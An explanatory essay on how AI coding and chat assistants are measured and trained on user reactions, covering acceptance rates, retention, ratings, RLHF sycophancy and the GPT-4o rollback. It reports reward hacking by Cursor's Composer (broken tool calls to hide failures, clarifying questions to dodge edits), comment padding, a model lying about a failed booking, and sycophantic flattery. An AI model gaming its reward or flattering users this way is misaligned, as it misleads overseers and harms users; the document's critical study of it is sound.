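Pressing Tab shows that the programmer wanted the text in the file at that moment, but not why. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that programmers often accept a suggestion to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it at once or check it later. They also reject suggestions by accident. A suggestion they reject deliberately may still have helped by giving them an idea.

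In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tracked what happened to Copilot suggestions after users accepted them. They worked at GitHub and had four weeks of logs from 2,047 users. For the average user, the software identified 13,085 moments when a suggestion might be appropriate and showed 1,872 suggestions, of which the user accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 of those were still unchanged and 382 were at least mostly unchanged. So users had edited or removed about half of what they accepted, and substantially changed or removed about a quarter.

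Some developers of these tools account for later edits in the metric. Ansible Lightspeed, a completion service for the automation language Ansible, has a "strong acceptance rate" that counts a suggestion only if the user keeps it and edits less than half of it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports a strong acceptance rate of 49.1 per cent and calls the plain rate misleading. But neither rate reflects an error the programmer never notices. The code without a name check in the encrypted-connection task would have counted as accepted, and probably as unchanged ten minutes later.

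An acceptance also reveals a good deal about the person. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion before it appeared. The network was right 92 per cent of the time on a sample balanced between acceptances and rejections. Two of its most important inputs were the developer's past acceptance ratio and the version of their editor. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers looked back over 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing at each one. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) reports that adding these labels raised the accuracy of predictions from 62 to 84 per cent.

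Acceptance also varies with experience, though not always in the same direction. Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept its inline suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from its agent, which carries out whole tasks. It attributes acceptance partly to each user's threshold for applying generated code. Comparing the acceptance rates of two products with different users is therefore risky. A company can avoid this particular problem with an A/B test, which randomly assigns its own users to two versions.

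### How the metric gained its standing

Ziegler and colleagues also surveyed the same users about Copilot. They averaged the answers to twelve statements, including "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", into a single productivity score and compared it with dozens of measures from the logs. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.24.

Measures of persistence did worse. The share of shown suggestions that users accepted and left unchanged for ten minutes had a correlation of 0.17 with the productivity score, and the share of *accepted* suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had a correlation of zero. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, but they thought it made sense in hindsight, because a rough template that helps a programmer make progress may be worth more than a perfect but obvious line. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*,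 the journal version of the study, concludes that the gains come from a suggestion's usefulness as a starting point, not its correctness as such.

This defence of the metric is reasonable, because an error in the suggestion may do little harm if the programmer is going to rewrite the code anyway. But it assumes the programmer will find the error while rewriting, and the survey could not measure whether that happens.

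The study validated acceptance rate against users' own reports of productivity, so both measures came from the same people. Someone who likes Copilot may be more willing both to press Tab and to agree that Copilot helps, and the two measures would then correlate even if the code were no better. The journal version found the correlation in every experience group, so experience alone does not explain it, but general enthusiasm for the tool might. The correlation is also weak, with a coefficient of 0.24, which means that acceptance rate accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the productivity score.

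Ziegler and colleagues themselves warned that perceived productivity is not necessarily actual productivity, and they declined to recommend acceptance rate as the sole criterion of quality. Some later papers were less careful. *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation* (2024) cites earlier research as showing that acceptance rate is the best metric of how helpful completions are in practice, without mentioning perception. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) does specify perceived productivity, but says that acceptance rate "strongly correlates" with it.

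*The RealHumanEval* compared acceptance with something other than opinion. Mozannar and colleagues gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. A solution counted only if it passed tests that the participants could not see. Some participants had no AI, some had inline suggestions and some had a chat window, and the models included a small and a larger version of Meta's CodeLlama, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. (All the models in the study are now several generations old.)

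Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with the larger CodeLlama took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller one took 10 seconds more. Yet the programmers who got inline suggestions accepted only 5 per cent of those from the larger model, against 9 per cent from the smaller one. A company choosing by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller model, even though it saved no time.

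But the evidence for this reversal is weak. The gap between 5 and 9 per cent could easily be chance (p = 0.19), as could the 64 seconds the larger model saved compared with no AI (p = 0.12). The times also come from both people who had inline suggestions and people who had chat, while the acceptance rates come only from the first group. Of the three models available in both forms, GPT-3.5 was best on each measure, with an acceptance rate of 15 per cent and a saving of 78 seconds. The study shows that acceptance rate can rank two models in the wrong order, but not that it usually does.

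The participants' comments suggest a reason. More than half of those with the larger CodeLlama complained that it lacked context, for instance that it suggested code in the wrong programming language, compared with about a third of those with the smaller model. The larger model's users may have been right to reject most of its suggestions and still have gained from the few they took. Accepted suggestions from the larger model were also more often still unchanged a minute later. In this study, persistence therefore ranked the two models in the same order as task time. It had been the poorer guide in GitHub's survey, but that survey measured opinion rather than time.

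### Shorter suggestions

Ziegler and colleagues noted that a company could raise acceptance without helping anyone by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. Suppose an assistant shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27, which was roughly Copilot's rate in the study. After the change, users see 100 first halves and accept 27, then see the 27 second halves and accept those too. They have accepted 54 of 127 suggestions, or 43 per cent, and the code in their files is the same.

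Optimisation can produce this effect without anyone planning it. A long suggestion can go wrong in more places than a short one, so the first line of a good answer is more likely to be accepted than the whole answer. *When to Show a Suggestion?* tested this with a model trained on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and found the fragment that the model rated most likely to be accepted. When at least the first line of the solution was in the file, the top-rated fragment came from the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, such as a word or symbol. The model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot displayed, and its filtering may have favoured short ones, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

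According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for "accepted and retained characters", which counts how much suggested text stays in the file. Splitting a suggestion in two doesn't raise this count, because the total number of characters is the same. The company reports that a new model raised retained characters by 20 per cent and acceptance rate by 12 per cent.

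Counting characters, by contrast, creates an incentive to write more. Comments are an easy way to add characters because they cannot break a program and a busy user may not delete them. During reinforcement learning, an early version of GitHub's model began producing long completions with too many comments. GitHub called this reward hacking and added penalties for unnecessary comments. However, GitHub says the training rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness, so counting retained characters may not have been the cause.

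### Fewer suggestions

An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that users are likely to reject. *When to Show a Suggestion?* estimated this effect using old Copilot logs in which users had accepted 22.5 per cent of suggestions. A filter could have hidden 52.9 per cent of the suggestions, of which users had rejected 91.3 per cent. Out of every 100 suggestions, it would have hidden about 48 that users had rejected and between four and five that they had accepted. About 47 would have remained, including 18 acceptances, which is a rate of 38 per cent with no change to the model or the code it wrote. (The paper gives 45.6 per cent but describes this as a likely overestimate.) The paper notes that Goodhart's law applies to acceptance rate, and that only a study with users could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive.

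Cursor trained this kind of restraint directly into Tab, its model for inline suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

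which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion when it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than one in four, and otherwise stays silent. The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated and takes account of a suggestion's size.

Cursor's reward is a better target than acceptance rate itself. A model rewarded on the rate alone would do best by showing only the suggestions most likely to be accepted. Under Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns zero, so withholding a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance gives up 0.15 on average. These values treat one acceptance as worth three unwanted interruptions, which is the designer's judgement and cannot be confirmed from the logs. An accepted suggestion also earns the same 0.75 whether it is right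 or wrong.

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions and has a 28 per cent higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The same calculation can be done for three releases of GitHub's "next edit suggestions", a Copilot feature that predicts where and how the programmer will next change the code. GitHub compared each release with the version then in use.

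| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release has the smallest rise in acceptance rate, but it is the only one after which users accepted many more suggestions. In the other three cases, the model may write code of the same quality as before and be better at choosing when to offer a suggestion. The figures fit that explanation just as well as they fit a large improvement in the code, which is what a reader who saw only the acceptance rate would probably infer.

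Showing fewer suggestions still has some value. If the old Tab model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would dismiss only about 49 instead of 70. Participants in *The RealHumanEval* complained that frequent suggestions broke their train of thought, and GitHub made its May release after developers said they were seeing too many. After that release, users hid suggestions 20 per cent less often. So these models probably improved the experience of programming. The benefit would be clearer if companies reported the number of unwanted suggestions per hour alongside the acceptance rate.

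### Training an agent on users' reactions

Cursor's agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits several files at once, so users can't judge its work with a single Tab press, as they can a line completion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and ships a retrained model as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the retrained model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to persist in the codebase, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

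The training also produced two reward hacks. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This kept the failures out of the training data and avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

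The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not making an edit. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good agent does ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not simply penalise them, but under this reward asking never became worse than editing. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

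In both hacks, Composer kept an unfavourable verdict from counting, which didn't require the user to believe anything false. A student might raise their average in the same way by missing the exams they expect to fail. Tab also keeps likely rejections off the record by staying silent, but its silence benefits the user.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no evidence outside the benchmark to expose the cheating. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must by definition produce a better model, and each hack in effect identifies a flaw to fix.

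The comparison with simulation is fair, because a user can complain about an unhelpful answer that passes a fixed set of automatic tests. But the rest of the argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. Such a reward would be the goal itself, and developers only have a metric. Composer's two hacks occurred because its reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor says it caught the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, so that bug report did not come from users.

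The argument works for failures that users notice, and users vary greatly in how many they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call a failure invisible when the output is wrong or inadequate but the user does not react to the problem, and may even thank the AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6 per cent of failures were invisible among the users least skilled at working with AI, compared with 22.1 per cent among the most skilled. Both figures come from AI conversations in general, not only programming sessions.

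The most fluent users also had a higher overall failure rate, 64 per cent against 24 per cent for the least fluent. Multiplying each group's failure rate by the share of its failures that were invisible gives a rate of invisible failure of about 14 per cent for the most fluent users and 21 per cent for the least fluent, so even skilled users miss a fair number. A developer who trains on the reactions of the least fluent group would learn of only one failure in seven, and the rest would look like successes.

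Cursor also runs each retrained Composer through offline tests before release, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from its engineers' own coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated tasks, with rewards for correct and concise code and additional rewards for good behaviour. That training also had problems, such as the model beginning to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. Live users and offline tests miss different things, so there is good reason to use both.

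### Code that stays in the codebase

Persistence seems like a stricter test than acceptance, because the code has to remain in place through further work. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. It treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and pasting in an error report as a sign that it did not.

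Keep Rate removes one weakness of acceptance, since code that the user deletes after a quick look no longer counts. But it still depends partly on the user's judgment, because a user who has not noticed a flaw has no reason to change the code. The developer whose encrypted connection worked would have kept the code and moved on to the next feature, which would have satisfied both of Cursor's tests.

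In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in almost 18,000 logged sessions with coding agents. When the person and the agent both wrote code, 55.9 per cent of the agent's code survived into commits, the saved versions of a project. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote practically everything, 65.0 per cent survived. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in the joint ones and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Ranking by survival would therefore put vibe coding above joint coding, despite its higher rate of vulnerabilities. Baumann and colleagues say that the higher survival may reflect either better-targeted output or less scrutiny by users. People may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the comparison cannot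 show which explanation is right.

Retention figures are more informative when they record what kind of change altered or removed the code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to a year after developers merged them. Developers changed or removed agents' code about as often as human code overall, so a retention figure alone would have shown little difference. However, they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, at a 46 per cent higher rate in the agents' code. The maintenance burden of agents' code was also about 6 per cent higher for each additional ten percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if unreviewed errors surface later.

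Even the retention figure depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the same survival analysis on 854,139 lines, varying such choices as whether to count lines or whole contributions. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed developers changing the autonomous agent Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the analysis accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project. They also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result on corrective changes depended on how the software classified the purpose of each change. Retention figures from two companies may therefore measure quite different things.

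### When employers track the number

Managers also adopted acceptance rate from product teams. LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article for engineering managers, describes it as the standard measure of coding assistants and reports growing doubts about it. Laura Tacho of the developer-analytics company DX told LeadDev that the rate was informative when companies were learning whether the tools were useful at all, but strongly advised against using it as a key signal of productivity. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warned that developers might accept more suggestions just to look productive.

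A developer can easily inflate the acceptance rate by pressing Tab, deleting the text and writing their own version, because the log will still record an acceptance. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepts 80 per cent of suggestions and who is presumably no more productive for it. A retention measure is harder to game this way because the developer would have to leave the unwanted code in place, although that could be worse for the project.

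The available evidence of developers inflating a metric concerns AI use in general. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 developers by the software company Adaptavist, in which 52 per cent said they used AI more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations, and 47 per cent said they were judged on how much they used it instead of on the quality of their work. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because of "tokenmaxxing", the practice of running up token counts. Developers who inflate their usage to satisfy a manager would probably inflate their acceptance rate too if that were the target, but neither report measures acceptance rate.

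### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply

When a company picks the best of many candidates by acceptance rate, the winner's measured gain will tend to overstate the real one unless the company measures it again on different users. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. GitHub, for example, tested nearly thirty models over one summer before it found one good enough to replace its May release.

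The experiment with code fragments is the best evidence of extremal Goodhart. A predictor trained on the suggestions Copilot showed was useful for predicting which of them users would accept. But when the researchers used it to find the top-rated fragment among all possible fragments, the result was often a single token, which is almost useless to a programmer.

A developer can raise the acceptance rate without improving the code by splitting suggestions or hiding the doubtful ones. This metric manipulation is a form of causal Goodhart. The case for this is strong, since it follows from the arithmetic and fits the published figures for Tab and two of GitHub's releases. Whether it does harm depends on the change. Splitting a suggestion only adds a keystroke, while hiding a bad one spares the user an interruption.

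Composer's hacks are documented examples of adversarial Goodhart, although its reward came from several signals about edits, not just acceptance rate. Developers with an acceptance target would be another example, but the evidence for this is so far indirect.

The influence path is still the least studied of these risks. Training on acceptance could favour code that only looks right, because a user who glances at a suggestion for a second or two can judge little beyond its appearance. Cursor and GitHub do not report what share of wrong suggestions their users accepted before and after training. Without that false-approval rate, nobody can tell how much of a rise in acceptance came from wrong suggestions that looked right.

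## User ratings and preferences

Products can record acceptances as people work, but they have to ask for ratings. Ratings usually take one of three forms. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether the user judged an answer good or bad. A rating scale, say from 1 to 7, also records how good the user thought the answer was, though one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 6. In a pairwise choice, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Each user then only has to apply their own standard consistently, but the choice is relative, so picking the better of two wrong answers leaves the same record as picking the better of two right ones.

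The approval formula applies directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When users choose between two answers, the equivalent of a false approval is preferring the worse one because it is more convincing or more pleasant to read.

### Who chooses to rate

Users rate very few of the answers they get. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI assistant can attach to a message. Users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. Hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and chats in which users bonded with the AI, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly.

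*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved a chatbot in production, describes problems with using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to measure quality. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained to predict ratings favoured long answers over questions. (Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many questions.) Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, which made flattery look like a sign of quality. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings well by recognising the activity, regardless of the answer's quality.

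An assistant can improve its ratings by changing who leaves them, without changing anyone's opinion of its work. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 300 are not. If 2 per cent of the satisfied users and 6 per cent of the dissatisfied users leave a rating, the assistant gets 14 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down, or 44 per cent positive. If a friendly goodbye raises the rating rate among satisfied users to 4 per cent, the assistant gets 28 thumbs up and the same 18 thumbs down, or 61 per cent positive.

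### From ratings to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer a model tries out in training, and users have rated only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Developers therefore train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict what people would say about the rest. For pairwise choices, they usually use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

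Here r(y) is the score that the preference model gives to answer y. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Thumbs and hearts each rate a single answer rather than a pair, so they need a different method. Han and colleagues trained a small language model on a million examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. Whichever method developers use, they then train the assistant to get high scores from the resulting preference model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The preference model learns whatever reliably predicts approval, so if raters tend to approve confident mistakes, it will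 score those mistakes highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

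OpenAI then ran the combined model through offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, and chose to launch it because the users in the A/B test had responded well.

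The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On 28 April it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The A/B test could not have caught this problem because, like the training signal, it relied on user approval. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward had strengthened whatever earned a thumbs-up, including agreement that users enjoyed but shouldn't have received, so the approval rate was likely to rise whether or not the model had become more useful. The offline tests did not depend on user approval, but they didn't cover sycophancy. The expert testers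 were the only check that was independent of user approval and also picked up the change, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results.

How much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data is less certain. OpenAI initially thought that several changes together may have weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes. The case is stronger evidence that user approval failed as a check than that it was the main cause.

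In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later notice the fault, as when someone regrets a decision the assistant encouraged, but not when they never discover the mistake. OpenAI also promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, which addresses the failure more directly.

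### Why agreement earns high ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether people rate sycophantic advice more highly. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life over eight turns with an AI model that was set either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them.

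On seven-point scales, participants who got the endorsing model rated the quality of its responses 0.46 points higher. They felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Some described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may really have been in the right. Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, avoided that problem by using disputes from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the writer and read a single reply. The endorsing replies again received higher ratings and made participants feel more in the right. The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings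 may come from people disliking disapproval.

A user who gives a reply a low rating may still have been influenced by it. In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all the replies. Participants rated the quality of the replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but endorsement shifted their view of the dispute about as much under either belief.

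### How training amplifies a small bias

A mild preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency to agree in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this happens. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They take a request that contains a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For a model trained to maximise reward with a penalty for drift, the result is

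change in share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of answers that agreed before training. The quantity m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average among correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. The number β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Since Z is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

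Suppose 30 per cent of answers agree at first, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time when comparing it with one that does not agree. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers have a lead of 0.41 points, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Optimisation pressure β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
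| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row, yet training harder on the same data is enough to turn a model that usually corrects the user into one that almost never does.

Under light training, the direction of the effect depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement, which gives more weight to lopsided results than a simple count of wins does. If raters favour agreement by 57 to 43 in nine pairs out of ten but favour correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction. A few errors that raters find outrageous can therefore offset a mild bias towards agreement in most pairs.

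Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored the answers with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers, while the same procedure reduced it on the other questions. Optimising for human preferences therefore often makes a model more truthful, but an average over all questions could hide the cases where it makes the model less truthful.

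Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request rates the answers. An answer that repeats a user's misconception will look correct to that user, while another rater may not share the misconception. The conjecture is untested, but if it is right, team evaluations are especially prone to the bias, because the participant normally both writes the requests and rates the answers.

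They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, with the penalty just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example above, it would be 0.41 points, equal to the lead. To apply the penalty, developers need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, even when it is only implied. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

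### Training on live reactions

Han and colleagues included users' reactions in the reward and tested the result on real people. They trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. The first version had no reward for predicted heart reactions, the second had a small one, and the third had one three times as large. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the small reward increased heart reactions by 9.7 per cent and the large one by 28 per cent.

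The assistant became noticeably more cheerful. When the researchers made the reward for hearts too large, it also began to repeat goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation. Helpfulness and safety scores, which came from models trained on expert annotators' judgements, fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further under the larger reward. The heart predictor also sometimes penalised proper refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset the penalty.

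Williams and colleagues, whose model learned from simulated users to lie about a failed booking, tried two ways to prevent such behaviour. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so those results could give developers false confidence. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

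Users are easier to exploit than paid annotators. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A conversation gives it much more information about the user, who may reveal their opinions, worries and gullibility before rating anything. Developers can't simply withhold this information, because an assistant needs it to give personal help.

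### Harm that users notice and harm they don't

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this problem in real ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude. They sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify them for three risks. The assistant might distort a user's beliefs (for example, by confirming a fantasy of persecution), their value judgements (for example, by delivering moral verdicts on a partner) or their actions (for example, by scripting the messages they send in a relationship).

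Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or made a judgement that was not really theirs.

These results make sense if users' ratings reflect only what they have noticed by the time they rate. Someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory feels better informed and has no reason to complain, whereas someone who lost a friend after sending a message the assistant wrote knows that something went wrong. The low ratings in the second case partly result from the method, because the researchers identified many of those cases from expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".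 The high ratings among people who had adopted false beliefs are more informative because they can't be explained by this selection.

The study's ratings each applied to a whole conversation, so users may have been rating something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant, and people who draw an AI into such conversations may rate generously in general. The pattern did hold within every subject area, so a difference in topics doesn't explain it. The classifier was within one step of human labels more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-step scale one step can separate "mild" from "moderate".

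Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, of the kind used to train Claude, that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large samples. Picking from larger samples barely changed the share of harmful answers. The preference model evidently lacked the strong bias of the raw thumbs data, but it did not correct harmful behaviour either. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

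### Raters who miss a swap

Relying on user ratings assumes that raters know which answer they preferred. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions*, using a technique from psychology. Fifty paid online raters each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per rater, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one the rater had chosen.

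Raters did not object in 91 per cent of the 200 cases where the answer they had chosen was swapped for another (95 per cent confidence interval: 86.2 to 94.2 per cent). Thirty-nine of the 50 raters missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the answer that replaced it for its "specific and accurate information", though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

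The swap came after the raters chose, so their original choices may have been sensible, and the result does not mean that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong. The raters were also judging unfamiliar text about other people's questions, and users may remember answers to their own questions better. Some raters probably noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40 per cent showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. The study does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rating reflects a firm preference. Users who are asked to justify a thumbs-up may make up a plausible reason on the spot.

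Wu then measured how unreliable labels affect a preference model by reversing some of the labels in a standard dataset. In the smaller of two models, reversing 10 per cent of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. But reversing about 16 per cent halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. In the larger model, the gap halved at 33 per cent. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number on easy pairs, and raters are likely to be least sure about the closest pairs.

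Reversing half the labels removed all information about preferences from the data. As Wu let a preference model trained on these labels choose from more answers, it still gave higher scores to the answers it chose, but a model trained on the original labels did not score those answers any higher.

### What a thumbs-down is worth

OpenAI defends thumbs data on the ground that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the approval formula supports this. If users rate every answer in the earlier example, 80 per cent of assistant A's thumbs-downs go to wrong answers. The figure is 82 per cent for assistant B, which is no more accurate but misleads its users more. However, B's users complain about only 35 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 60 per cent for A. Developers can therefore learn a lot by investigating complaints, but a fall in complaints does not prove that the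 product has improved.

The honest error reports in the booking simulation are one of the exceptions. Something did go wrong from the user's point of view, but the assistant's answer was not at fault.

User ratings also provide information that is hard to get elsewhere. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines, which may not match what users care about. For qualities such as tone, length or the style of a story, the user's preference is much of what the developer wants to know. A pairwise choice suits these questions well if the two answers are equally correct.

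Another defence of ratings is that they predict whether people come back. Among new users of Meta's assistant, a ten-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5 per cent higher. This makes it less likely that ratings are momentary whims. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice also made people more inclined to return, so retention may have the same bias as ratings.

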